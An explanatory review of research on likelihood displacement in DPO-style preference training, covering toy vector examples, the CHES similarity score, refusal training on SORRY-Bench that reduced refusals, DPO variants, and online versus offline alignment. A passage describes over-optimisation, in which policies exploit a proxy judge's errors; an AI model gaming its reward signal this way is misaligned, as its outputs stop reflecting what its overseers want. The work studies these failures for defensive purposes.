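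The early steps may still matter most in practice, because ordinary DPO trains on each pair only a few times. But the clear early swing to the opposite answer appeared in only one model. In Gemma-2B, "yes" and "Yeah" were among the words whose probability had risen most at step five in at most three of ten runs. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among them in one run out of five. The experiment shows that training on a harmless preference can briefly make the opposite answer likely, but not that it usually does.

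Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without the initial SFT. The largest drops then ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability early in training in seven of Gemma-2B's ten runs on "No" over "Never". When IPO replaced DPO, most drops were much smaller, but OLMo-1B's probability for "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while its probability for "Yes" rose by 0.50.

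These results show that the fall can occur without several of the causes proposed earlier. It occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on a single pair, although some researchers had blamed interference between many training pairs, or models too small to fit them all. It also occurred in models that had skipped the initial SFT, to which *From r to Q* traced it, though SFT may well contribute.

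### How pushing down "Never" can raise "Yes"

To choose its next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden vector h. Each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z of the same dimension. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product W_z · h, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A token is therefore probable when its output vector points in roughly the same direction as h.

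A DPO step on a one-token pair changes both kinds of vector. It moves h in the direction W_c − W_r, where W_c and W_r are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. It also moves W_c a little towards h and W_r a little away from it. Writing p_c and p_r for the two tokens' probabilities and W_avg for the average of all output vectors, weighted by probability, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

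(1 − p_c + p_r) · ‖h‖² + (W_c − W_avg) · (W_c − W_r)

The first term comes from moving the output vectors and is never negative. The second comes from moving h and can be negative when W_c and W_r overlap, because moving h away from "Never" then also moves it away from "No".

Suppose the model has only three tokens and its vectors have two dimensions. The first dimension might represent how negative an answer is.

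- "No" has the output vector (2, 1).
- "Never" has (4, −1).
- "Yes" has (−3, 1).
- The hidden vector is (0.2, 0.8).

The logits are 1.2 for "No", 0 for "Never" and 0.2 for "Yes", which gives probabilities of 60%, 18% and 22%. Training prefers "No" to "Never", so h moves in the direction (2, 1) − (4, −1) = (−2, 2). Both answers are negative but "Never" is more so, and the difference between them therefore points away from negative answers altogether. The dot product of each output vector with this direction shows how the token's logit responds:

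- "No": 2 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −2
- "Never": 4 × (−2) + (−1) × 2 = −10
- "Yes": (−3) × (−2) + 1 × 2 = +8

"No" becomes less likely because its dot product with "Never" (7) is larger than its dot product with itself (5). The two terms of the formula are about 0.40 and −0.76, so the movement of the output vectors offsets only about half of the decrease. The next table shows three steps in which both h and the output vectors move, with a step size of 0.05 that includes β, the learning rate and the gradient weight.

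| Step | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 18% | 22% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 49% | 6% | 45% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 41% | 3% | 57% | 15 |

The DPO loss depends only on the last column, which improves at every step. After three steps, the most likely answer is "Yes", which isn't in any training pair.

The vectors in this example are made up, and the outcome depends on them. Razin and colleagues examined the vectors of real models by splitting the difference W_c − W_r into a part along the chosen token's own vector and a part at right angles to it. A large part at right angles leaves room for tokens unrelated to the chosen one to gain. This part was the larger one in all six combinations of model and pair, from 0.71 against 0.67 for Llama-3-8B's "Sure" over "Yes" to 3.14 against 0.16 for Gemma-2B's "No" over "Never". But its relative size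 did not predict whether opposite answers would gain. They rarely did in Gemma-2B, which had by far the most lopsided split, while in OLMo-1B, where the split was 2.26 against 1.62, "Yes" rose in every run. Whether "Yes" gains depends on whether its own vector lies in the direction of the difference, which the split does not measure.

The theory predicts that if h stays fixed and only the output vectors move, the chosen token can never lose probability, because the second term of the formula vanishes. This counts against an explanation by Ren and Sutherland (2024), who analysed a model with h fixed and described a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves its probability mainly to answers that are already likely. Razin and colleagues proved that in such a model the upward push on the chosen token always makes up for the squeeze, so displacement requires the hidden vector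 h to change.

A larger dataset can make displacement worse, because updates from one prompt carry over to others with similar hidden vectors. In the part of Persona that Razin and colleagues used, the hidden vectors of every two prompts had a positive dot product. Suppose one pair teaches the model to prefer "No". A second pair conflicts with it if "No" is the rejected answer, but a pair that doesn't contain "No" can also lower its probability. For example, suppose the second pair teaches "Sure" over "Maybe", and the model already gives "Sure" more probability than "Maybe" on the first pair's prompt. The second pair's update then raises the probability of "Sure" on that prompt too, partly by lowering the probability of "No".

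### From single tokens to long responses

A long response has a hidden vector at every position, computed from the prompt and the tokens so far. Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to long responses by treating each vector as a free parameter that training can change independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all the vectors, so changing one changes many others. The theorems also describe only the direction of change at a given moment, and apply only to very small training steps.

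Under this assumption, the change in the chosen response's log-probability includes one term for every pairing of a position in the chosen response with a position in either response. Each term is the dot product of the two hidden vectors multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient depends on how the model's predictions at the two positions differ from the tokens that actually follow. In three models and two datasets, on average more than 69% of the coefficients were positive. Razin and colleagues simplified by setting them all to one and dropping the terms for the output vectors, and they called the result the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

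CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the responses are more similar and, according to the theory, the chosen response's probability should fall further. The formula has the same form as the bracket ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r in the single-step calculation for DPO, but with the sign reversed and summed hidden vectors in place of gradients. The score takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass per response.

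Because CHES leaves out the output vectors, it cannot explain the single-token results, which depend entirely on those vectors. A one-token answer has a single hidden vector, which the model computes from the prompt before it produces the answer. H_c and H_r are therefore identical, and the score is zero for every pair of one-token answers, whether they are "No" and "Never" or "Yes" and "No". The score is also zero when two long responses differ only in their last token.

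The score is also sensitive to length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors were positive, so every extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every position in both responses had the same unit-length hidden vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would give a score of 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 200 × 100 − 200² = −20,000. A variant that divides each response's sum of hidden vectors by its number of tokens gives zero in both cases. Razin and colleagues later used this length-normalised version to filter data for refusal training.

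### Which pairs cause the most displacement

The test on real data used a random sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues computed each pair's CHES score and formed five groups of 512 pairs: the lowest scores, the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO on each group for one pass (16 updates) and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that group's chosen responses. They repeated the procedure with two other similarity measures, ranking the pairs once by length-adjusted edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one response into the other) and once by the dot product of the two responses' final hidden vectors.

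The higher a group's CHES scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. The other two measures showed no such pattern. In nearly every group formed with those measures, chosen responses gained probability, and the few falls were small. The results were similar with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences.

This is good evidence that CHES finds the pairs whose chosen responses lose the most probability, but it is less clear that similarity is the reason. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often much longer than the chosen one. In one of these pairs, for Gemma-2B, the chosen response is a 268-token tutorial on braiding hair and the rejected response is a 564-token tutorial on the same braid. A low-scoring pair for OLMo-1B has a chosen answer of 483 tokens about airline seating and a rejected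 one of 93. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, and a larger gradient for the rejected response is one of the conditions under which the chosen one loses probability. The comparison did not include a ranking by length difference alone, which would have shown how much the hidden vectors add.

Before this, the leading explanation for displacement was edit distance. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens, and demonstrated the effect in controlled settings. The explanation is plausible where the responses share text after the point where they differ. Suppose both continue with the same word, to which the model gives a probability of 90% in the chosen response and 60% in the rejected one. Raising the chosen response pushes the word's logit up in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while lowering the rejected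 response pushes it down in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the hidden vectors at the two positions are nearly the same, the logit falls overall, and the word becomes less likely in the chosen response as well.

"No" and "Never" have no tokens in common, so shared wording cannot be the only cause of displacement. The UltraFeedback test also shows that edit distance predicts displacement poorly in a dataset of ordinary chat responses. The test is weaker evidence against Pal and colleagues' original claim, because the 512 most similar pairs out of 5,000 may still differ in many places. Their claim could still hold for a dataset of worked sums where each pair differs in one digit. Razin and colleagues point out that displacement would be especially harmful there, because a sum has few correct answers and almost any probability that the chosen response loses goes to a wrong one. Several earlier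 studies had found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

CHES also doesn't show which responses gain the lost probability. The theorem for long responses includes a formula for how any other response's probability changes, but its coefficients can have either sign, and Razin and colleagues left open which responses usually gain. They note that DPO has often made models better at following instructions in general, which suggests that displacement in such training is often benign.

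### The part played by the rejected response

Other researchers have looked for the problem in the loss function. *Rethinking DPO* attributes the problem to the term for the rejected response, and gives the example of a reference model that assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β = 0.1, if training raises the chosen response to 0.9 and halves the rejected one to 0.05, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. If the chosen response instead drops to 0.04 and the rejected one to 0.000001, the loss falls to 0.34. The second policy has a much lower loss, even though it has moved nearly half of all probability to responses outside the pair.

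Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, made a similar argument from the gradient. They differentiated the loss with respect to the two probabilities and found that the ratio of the rejected response's derivative to the chosen one's is

−π(chosen) / π(rejected)

When the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.004, the DPO loss is 100 times as sensitive to a given change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. Researchers concluded that DPO gradually stops making the chosen response more likely and only makes the rejected one less likely.

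This ratio overstates the imbalance, because training changes a model's parameters, not its probabilities directly. A very small probability also changes very little when the parameters change, which cancels the effect of the ratio. In the gradient that training follows, the log-probabilities of both responses have the same weight. If the model could adjust each response's logit independently, every step would raise the chosen logit as much as it lowered the rejected one, and the chosen response would never lose probability.

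The rejected term therefore cannot explain displacement on its own. The two responses must also be connected, as "No" and "Never" are by their overlapping vectors. Yan and colleagues in effect accept this, since they expect the chosen response to become less likely because it often shares tokens and patterns with the rejected one.

They also tracked this process in a toy model, a small neural network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were used as chosen responses, four appeared only as rejected ones, and two appeared in no pair. At first the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later in the 500 training passes, both groups lost probability and the two unseen responses gained it. Models that handle images as well as text can show the same pattern. In *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly under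 standard DPO, then declined steadily along with that of the rejected ones. A measurement early in training could therefore miss the problem.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that one DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often. The predicted win rate is 50% at the start of training, so a response that is chosen in one pair but rejected in several others will become less likely. This is a separate cause of displacement that does not require the responses to be similar. In the same analysis, a response that appears in no pair receives no update, but in a network with shared parameters the probability of such a response can still change substantially, as the rise of "Yes" shows.

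The problem persists despite newer variants of DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. The second paper adds that a pair may contain useful information even when a loss based on the gap between the responses handles it badly, because some other small change to the model might make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the two-dimensional example, moving the hidden vector from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.94), the same distance as in the first DPO step, raises "No" from 60% to 63% and lowers "Never" from 18% to 14%, while "Yes" gains only one point.

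## Refusal training that made models refuse less

A brief swing from "No" to "Yes" on one prompt is harmless by itself. Razin and colleagues then looked for the same effect where it could cause harm, in training chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Refusal was the only goal of the training, but the models refused far fewer requests afterwards.

### The SORRY-Bench experiment

Razin and colleagues took the 450 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and dropped 15 that lacked the human-labelled responses needed for a later comparison. They split the rest into a training set (85%, about 370 prompts) and a test set (15%, about 65). They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these prompts.

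Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled whether each was a refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise a reward model chose between them, though choosing at random led to similar results. The models were then trained with DPO for one pass over the data, about 12 updates, with β set to 0.1.

On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts and in models trained with IPO instead of DPO.

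Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of similar responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair trained the model to prefer one way of refusing to another, much as the earlier pairs had trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". One prompt asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. The model wrote the email after training, even though both responses in the pair were refusals. The chosen response began "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme", and the rejected one began "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme".

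Training on only the two-refusal pairs lowered refusal rates as much as training on all the pairs, and so did training on only the pairs with two non-refusals. The second result is harder to explain, because if similar responses always pushed probability towards the opposite kind of answer, these pairs should have made the models refuse more. Perhaps the probability that one compliant response loses goes mostly to other compliant responses, or perhaps part of the drop in refusals has a more general cause. Earlier studies had found that even SFT on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals.

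The training also used a fairly high learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and kept the largest one that still reduced the loss over the whole pass. It was 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback test. A lower rate might have reduced refusals less, but the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because one of the remedies below prevented the drop in refusals without changing it.

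### Why the model's own responses did not prevent it

Both responses in every pair came from the model in training, so the data were on-policy at the start. Sampling from the current model therefore does not prevent this failure by itself. It may have contributed, because a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals. If every response had an independent 80% chance of being a refusal, 64% of pairs would contain two refusals and 32% would contain one of each. At a refusal rate of 95%, about 90% of pairs would contain two refusals and under 10% would contain one of each. A model generates fewer useful pairs as it gets better at refusing, which is a problem for developers who repeat the procedure over several rounds.

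The experiment does not show that sampling throughout training would fail in the same way. Razin and colleagues sampled responses once and then kept the pairs fixed. By the end of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with about two-thirds of the prompts, but the fixed pairs did not reflect this change. New samples would have included many compliant responses, and the judge would have rated them worse than any refusal.

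### Filtering, imitation and clearer pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, those whose responses the model represents least alike. The second added an SFT term to the loss. The third replaced the model's responses with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, which came from a wide range of models. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over three runs.

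| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Much of that probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. A falling log-probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and developers have to check what the model writes.

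The filter favours pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves only about 18. Keeping up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, worked equally well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Avoiding that drop meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs, all of which had already been generated and judged.

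Filtering also reduced the amount of training. Eighteen pairs do not fill one batch of 32, so a single pass over them gives one update instead of 12. Fewer updates could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. Training on a random 5% of pairs would have been a useful control. So would a simpler filter that kept every pair with one refusal and one non-refusal, since the judge's labels already identify them.

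A developer could also sample more responses to find better pairs before discarding any. If a model refuses a given prompt 80% of the time, two samples have a 32% chance of including both a refusal and a non-refusal, while eight samples have an 83% chance. Razin and colleagues suggest using CHES to pick distinct pairs from a larger pool of responses, possibly from several models, but they leave this for future work.

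The SFT term works on the chosen response directly:

loss = DPO loss − λ · log π(chosen)

In the single-step calculation, the SFT term adds η · λ · ‖g_c‖² to the change in the chosen response's log-probability. In the earlier example, the gradients were parallel with lengths 1 and 2, and the bracket was −1. With β = 0.1 and the starting weight of 0.5, DPO contributes −0.05η and the SFT term contributes +λη, so the chosen response gains probability if λ is above 0.05. Razin and colleagues tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and got the highest refusal rates with 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT.

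Like MixDPO, this approach uses imitation where comparison provides little guidance. When both responses are refusals, it trains the model to refuse. But when both comply with the unsafe request, the SFT term trains the model to comply by imitating the preferred response. This may be why the approach helped less than filtering.

Each human-labelled pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Although these pairs were off-policy, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates did not fall. Off-policy pairs with a clear contrast worked better here than on-policy pairs with little contrast, though the comparison isn't quite even because Razin and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as high for the human-labelled pairs.

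All these refusal rates are for unsafe prompts only, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Later work on safety data also measures refusals of safe prompts. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects a compact subset of safety pairs for DPO, tests the trained models on 250 safe prompts, and *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusals of both harmful and benign prompts.

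### DPO-Positive: a penalty when the chosen response loses probability

Changing the loss avoids discarding data. Pal and colleagues, who blamed displacement on pairs with nearly identical wording, proposed DPO-Positive in the same work. *Rethinking DPO* gives its loss in terms of the implicit rewards r:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ · max(0, −r(chosen)) )

The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model. Below that level, the expression inside σ becomes (1 + λ) · r(chosen) − r(rejected), so the upward push on the chosen response is 1 + λ times as strong relative to the downward push on the rejected one. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used λ values from 5 to 500.

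In the earlier case, β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are −10 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are therefore −1 and −1.5, a gap of 0.5, and the DPO loss is 0.47. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 5 from that gap, which raises the loss to 4.5.

A large enough drop in the rejected response's probability can still offset the penalty. If its log-ratio falls from −15 to −65, the expression inside σ is 6 × (−1) + 6.5 = 0.5, and the loss returns to 0.47 even though the chosen response is no more probable than before. *Rethinking DPO* notes that the loss still reaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability goes to zero and the chosen one's does not, so the imbalance between the two remains. In practice, a large λ makes raising the chosen response's probability a much more effective way to reduce the loss. Razin and colleagues tested the SFT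 term but not DPO-Positive, so DPO-Positive's effect on their refusal data is unknown.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the method's usual abbreviation, DPOP, for a different loss, which penalises a third response that the reference model produces by always taking its most probable next token. If the reference model already refuses most unsafe prompts, that response would usually be a refusal, so the penalty could make the SORRY-Bench problem worse.

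### DPO-Shift: a weaker push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, kept the DPO loss but multiplied the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between zero and one:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − f · r(rejected) )

Setting f = 1 gives ordinary DPO. A smaller f weakens the downward push on the rejected response, which also weakens the side effect on the chosen response. The next table shows one step, in multiples of ηβw, for the pair with parallel gradients of lengths 1 and 2.

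| f | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting the chosen response also makes the model slower to separate it from the rejected one. At f = 0.5, the chosen response stops losing probability, but the model learns no preference from the pair.

Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off depends on g_c and g_r, the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Compared with DPO, one step changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · g_c · g_r. When f is below 1, this is an increase if the gradients point in similar directions. The extra change in the gap between the two log-probabilities is proportional to (1 − f) · (g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²), which is usually negative. On UltraFeedback's test set,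 with an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. In theory, the minority of pairs with opposed gradients would do better with f above 1, but when Yang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset with f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

The method still trains the model on pairs whose two responses are identical. Yang and colleagues found one such pair in UltraFeedback, where both responses were "Female." Under DPO the two gradients cancel, but with f = 0.9 a tenth of the upward push on the response's probability remains, so the pair acts as a weak form of SFT. Two nearly identical refusals would likewise push the model slightly towards refusing.

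*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that maintains the total length-normalised probability of the chosen and rejected responses, which limits how much probability can move to responses outside the pair.

### When displacement does little harm

Yang and colleagues tested general chat ability rather than refusals, and their results suggest that displacement mattered much less there. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o score the models' answers out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The average log-probability of the chosen responses on the test set fell under DPO, but the MT-Bench score rose from 5.64 to 6.51 for Llama-3-8B and from 5.88 to 6.88 for Qwen2-7B.

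Preventing the fall brought little further improvement. With f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on the chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. These perplexities correspond to average per-token probabilities (geometric means) of about 22% and 5%. Yet at this setting Llama-3-8B scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below DPO, and Qwen2-7B scored the same as DPO.

Other settings did better, with best scores of 6.74 for Llama-3-8B (f fixed at 0.9) and 7.04 for Qwen2-7B (f rising from 0.95 to 1 during training). But of the 16 settings tried on each model, seven beat DPO on Llama-3-8B and only three did on Qwen2-7B, so the advantage is small and depends on tuning. DPO-Shift won more consistently in a separate comparison, but the judge was instructed to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep such answers probable.

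Refusal training may be vulnerable for the same reason as arithmetic. The main alternative to refusing is complying, whereas most chat requests have many good answers. Filtering a general chat dataset as severely as the SORRY-Bench data could therefore remove many useful examples to prevent a mostly harmless effect. Razin and colleagues did not test whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following.

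No replication of the refusal experiment on larger or newer models appears to have been published as of October 2026. The original result rests on a few hundred prompts and two models with at most eight billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that it is universal. The closest evidence from a larger model comes from *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which studied how 26 models handle cultural questions. It found that OLMo-32B refused more of the sensitive questions after its DPO stage, and that the answers it did give were no less accurate. These questions were not unsafe requests, and the preference data were different, so the result shows only that DPO does not always reduce refusals.

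## Google DeepMind's test of fixed against freshly sampled responses

The refusal experiment left open whether fresh responses throughout training would have prevented the harm. Earlier in 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tested the value of fresh responses more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies with the same loss on fixed responses and on responses sampled during training. The second method, online training, did better, and they tested five possible explanations.

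The result is not obvious, because the online policies had no more human judgement to learn from than the offline ones. In most reinforcement learning, an agent gets new information about what earns reward by acting in its environment, whereas here the online policies' feedback came from a model trained on the same preference pairs as the offline policies.

### One loss and two sources of responses

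The test covered four tasks: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For each task, Tang and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. Such a model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that one is better. In place of human judges, it then relabelled every pair in the dataset and later judged the trained policies.

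The policies had 770 million parameters and started from the same SFT model, which had been trained to imitate both responses in every pair from all four datasets. This favoured offline training, because the fixed responses resembled the policy's initial outputs. Any disadvantage of offline training therefore had to come mainly from changes after training began.

Tang and colleagues trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which they call the proxy. At each step, the policy generated two responses to each of 32 prompts, the proxy picked the winner of each pair, and the policy was trained on these new pairs. The standard 4,000 steps produced 128,000 pairs. Both kinds of training used IPO, the squared-error loss that stops widening a gap once it reaches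 a fixed target.

Tang and colleagues did not tune online and offline training equally. They used one set of hyperparameters for the online runs, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. For the offline runs, they tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, up to 20,000 steps, and pooled the results.

A policy can also look better or worse simply because it has trained for longer. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. At many points in training, they recorded each policy's KL divergence and its win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed baseline, a strong policy trained online with verdicts from the large judge.

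In both kinds of training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy gets better at satisfying an imperfect substitute for the judge, whether a proxy model or a finite dataset, and eventually exploits the substitute's errors. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given distance and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. Its lead at the peak was large for summarisation and helpfulness but smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

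Comparing online and offline training at equal KL divergence does not account for the extra compute that online training needs to train a preference model and to generate text at every step.

### The same pairs in a different order

An online policy keeps changing, so over a whole run it may produce a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this wider coverage explained online training's advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset.

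Replaying the pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run exactly, because the same starting model receives the same updates. The replay matched the online run to within about 0.1% on training statistics such as the loss, with small numerical differences that grew over time. The researchers then randomly shuffled the pairs, leaving the prompts, responses and labels unchanged, and trained a new policy on them.

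Policies trained on the shuffled pairs generally did little better than those trained on the original fixed dataset, even after Tang and colleagues tried several hyperparameter settings. On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled pairs gave results much closer to those of online training. The labels cannot explain why shuffling removed most of the online advantage, since the same labels had worked well in their original order.

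The order matters because it determines how well the responses match the policy that learns from them. In the original run, the policy at step 2,000 trains on text it has just written. After a full shuffle, each batch is used an average of about 1,300 steps before or after the step at which it was written. Near the start, many of the responses come from much later policies, and the current policy would rarely produce them.

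When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, performance stayed about the same. It dropped substantially only with heavier shuffling, so a policy can learn from slightly outdated responses.

This result shows that coverage alone did not produce the online advantage under IPO, except perhaps on Chatbot Arena. Coverage may still be important, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses it as the basis for a theory of how online and offline methods differ. Developers cannot use the shuffled dataset to avoid online training, because they have to complete an online run to obtain it.

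### Better responses and closer responses

Shuffling also moves weak responses generated early in the run to the end of training, where they might undo what the policy has learned. More generally, the original datasets might contain poor responses, in which case a dataset generated entirely by a strong policy should help.

Tang and colleagues generated a preference dataset with the final policies from online training, which had very high win rates. These policies wrote both responses to each prompt, and the large judge labelled the pairs. Offline training on this dataset improved only slightly on the SFT model, even after 20,000 steps at several learning rates.

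They regard this as a conflict with the theory behind IPO. With β for the strength of the penalty, the theoretical optimum is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · e^(P(y beats the dataset's responses)/β)

They interpret this as an improvement on the policy that wrote the dataset. The formula does not strictly guarantee an improvement, because the penalty keeps the optimum close to the SFT model. With β = 0.1, a rise in win probability from 0 to 1 would justify a KL divergence of only 10. But the penalty does not obviously explain why training barely improved the policy over its starting point.

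Google DeepMind's explanation is that the theory assumes a dataset in which every possible response has some chance of appearing, but a strong policy rarely writes the responses that the SFT model would give. Pairs of its responses show which of two strong responses is better, but not that either is better than the model's current answer. Pairs of two refusals had a similar weakness, since they did not compare refusing with complying.

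Two more datasets helped separate the responses' quality from their closeness to the starting policy. In the table, "step 800" and "step 4,000" are the policies at those steps of the online run.

| Who wrote the two responses | Similar to the SFT model's output | Contrast within pairs | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | both responses | varied | among the best |
| SFT model and step 800 | one response | large | among the best |
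| Step 800 and step 4,000 | neither | large | poor |
| Step 4,000 for both | neither | smaller | poor |

The third dataset had better responses than the second and also a large contrast, but it worked much less well. Having at least one response from the SFT model seemed to matter most. Training on such a pair can teach the policy to improve on its current responses, because the pair compares one of them with an alternative. Neither of the first two datasets beat the other on every task.

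These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of closeness to the policy, because changing the source of a response also changes its quality and its contrast with the other response. They do show that strong responses and a clear contrast are not enough when both responses are far from the policy. Pairs from other models did work well in the refusal experiment, but one response in each of those pairs was a refusal, which the models being trained already gave to most of the prompts.

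### Better classifiers that write worse responses

A policy can serve as a classifier by picking the response with the higher implicit reward. Perhaps the proxy preference model was a more accurate classifier than the offline policy, and making the policy more accurate would also improve the responses it generates.

The proxy agreed with the large judge on about 70% to 90% of the training pairs, depending on the task, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. It was also more accurate than the offline policies on responses generated during the online run, although its accuracy fell as those responses moved away from its training data. That decline may partly explain why online training eventually over-optimises.

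But classification accuracy did not predict response quality. Online policies classified the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time, yet they generated better responses than the offline policies. Even among offline policies, accuracy and win rate had little relationship. Improving how accurately offline policies classify fixed pairs is therefore unlikely to close the gap with online policies.

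A policy can have one of the two abilities without the other. Suppose, for example, that it gives responses A and B a probability of 0.1% each, and the judge prefers A. A third response, C, is better than both but does not appear in any pair.

- Offline training might lower A to 0.05% and B to 0.005%. The policy now classifies the pair correctly, but nothing in the loss has told it to write C.
- Online training might move most of the probability to C, while A falls to 0.01% and B to 0.02%. The policy now gets the fixed pair wrong, but its usual answer is better.

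Classification depends on how two particular probabilities have changed relative to each other, but the quality of the writing depends on which responses have most of the probability. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs related examples in which one policy has a lower DPO loss than another but also a lower win rate.

None of the policies was close to the theoretical optimum. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy would correctly rank any two responses, including two of its own. When Tang and colleagues had policies rank pairs of their own responses, neither online nor offline policies did significantly better than chance.

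The researchers also tracked the log-probability of the winning responses in the original dataset. It fell under every kind of training, including online training and training on the shuffled pairs, but most steeply under ordinary offline training. Some decline is expected after SFT on those responses, but the offline policies' accuracy rose as the log-probability fell, so these policies often separated the pairs by lowering the probabilities of both responses.

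This kind of accuracy can also exaggerate what a policy has learned. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used a stricter test. A policy passes on a pair if it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, with no reference model involved. Zephyr-7B-DPO passed on 42% of pairs from AlpacaFarm, or 54% after adjusting for length. The researchers calculated that a perfectly optimised model would typically pass on 98% or more.

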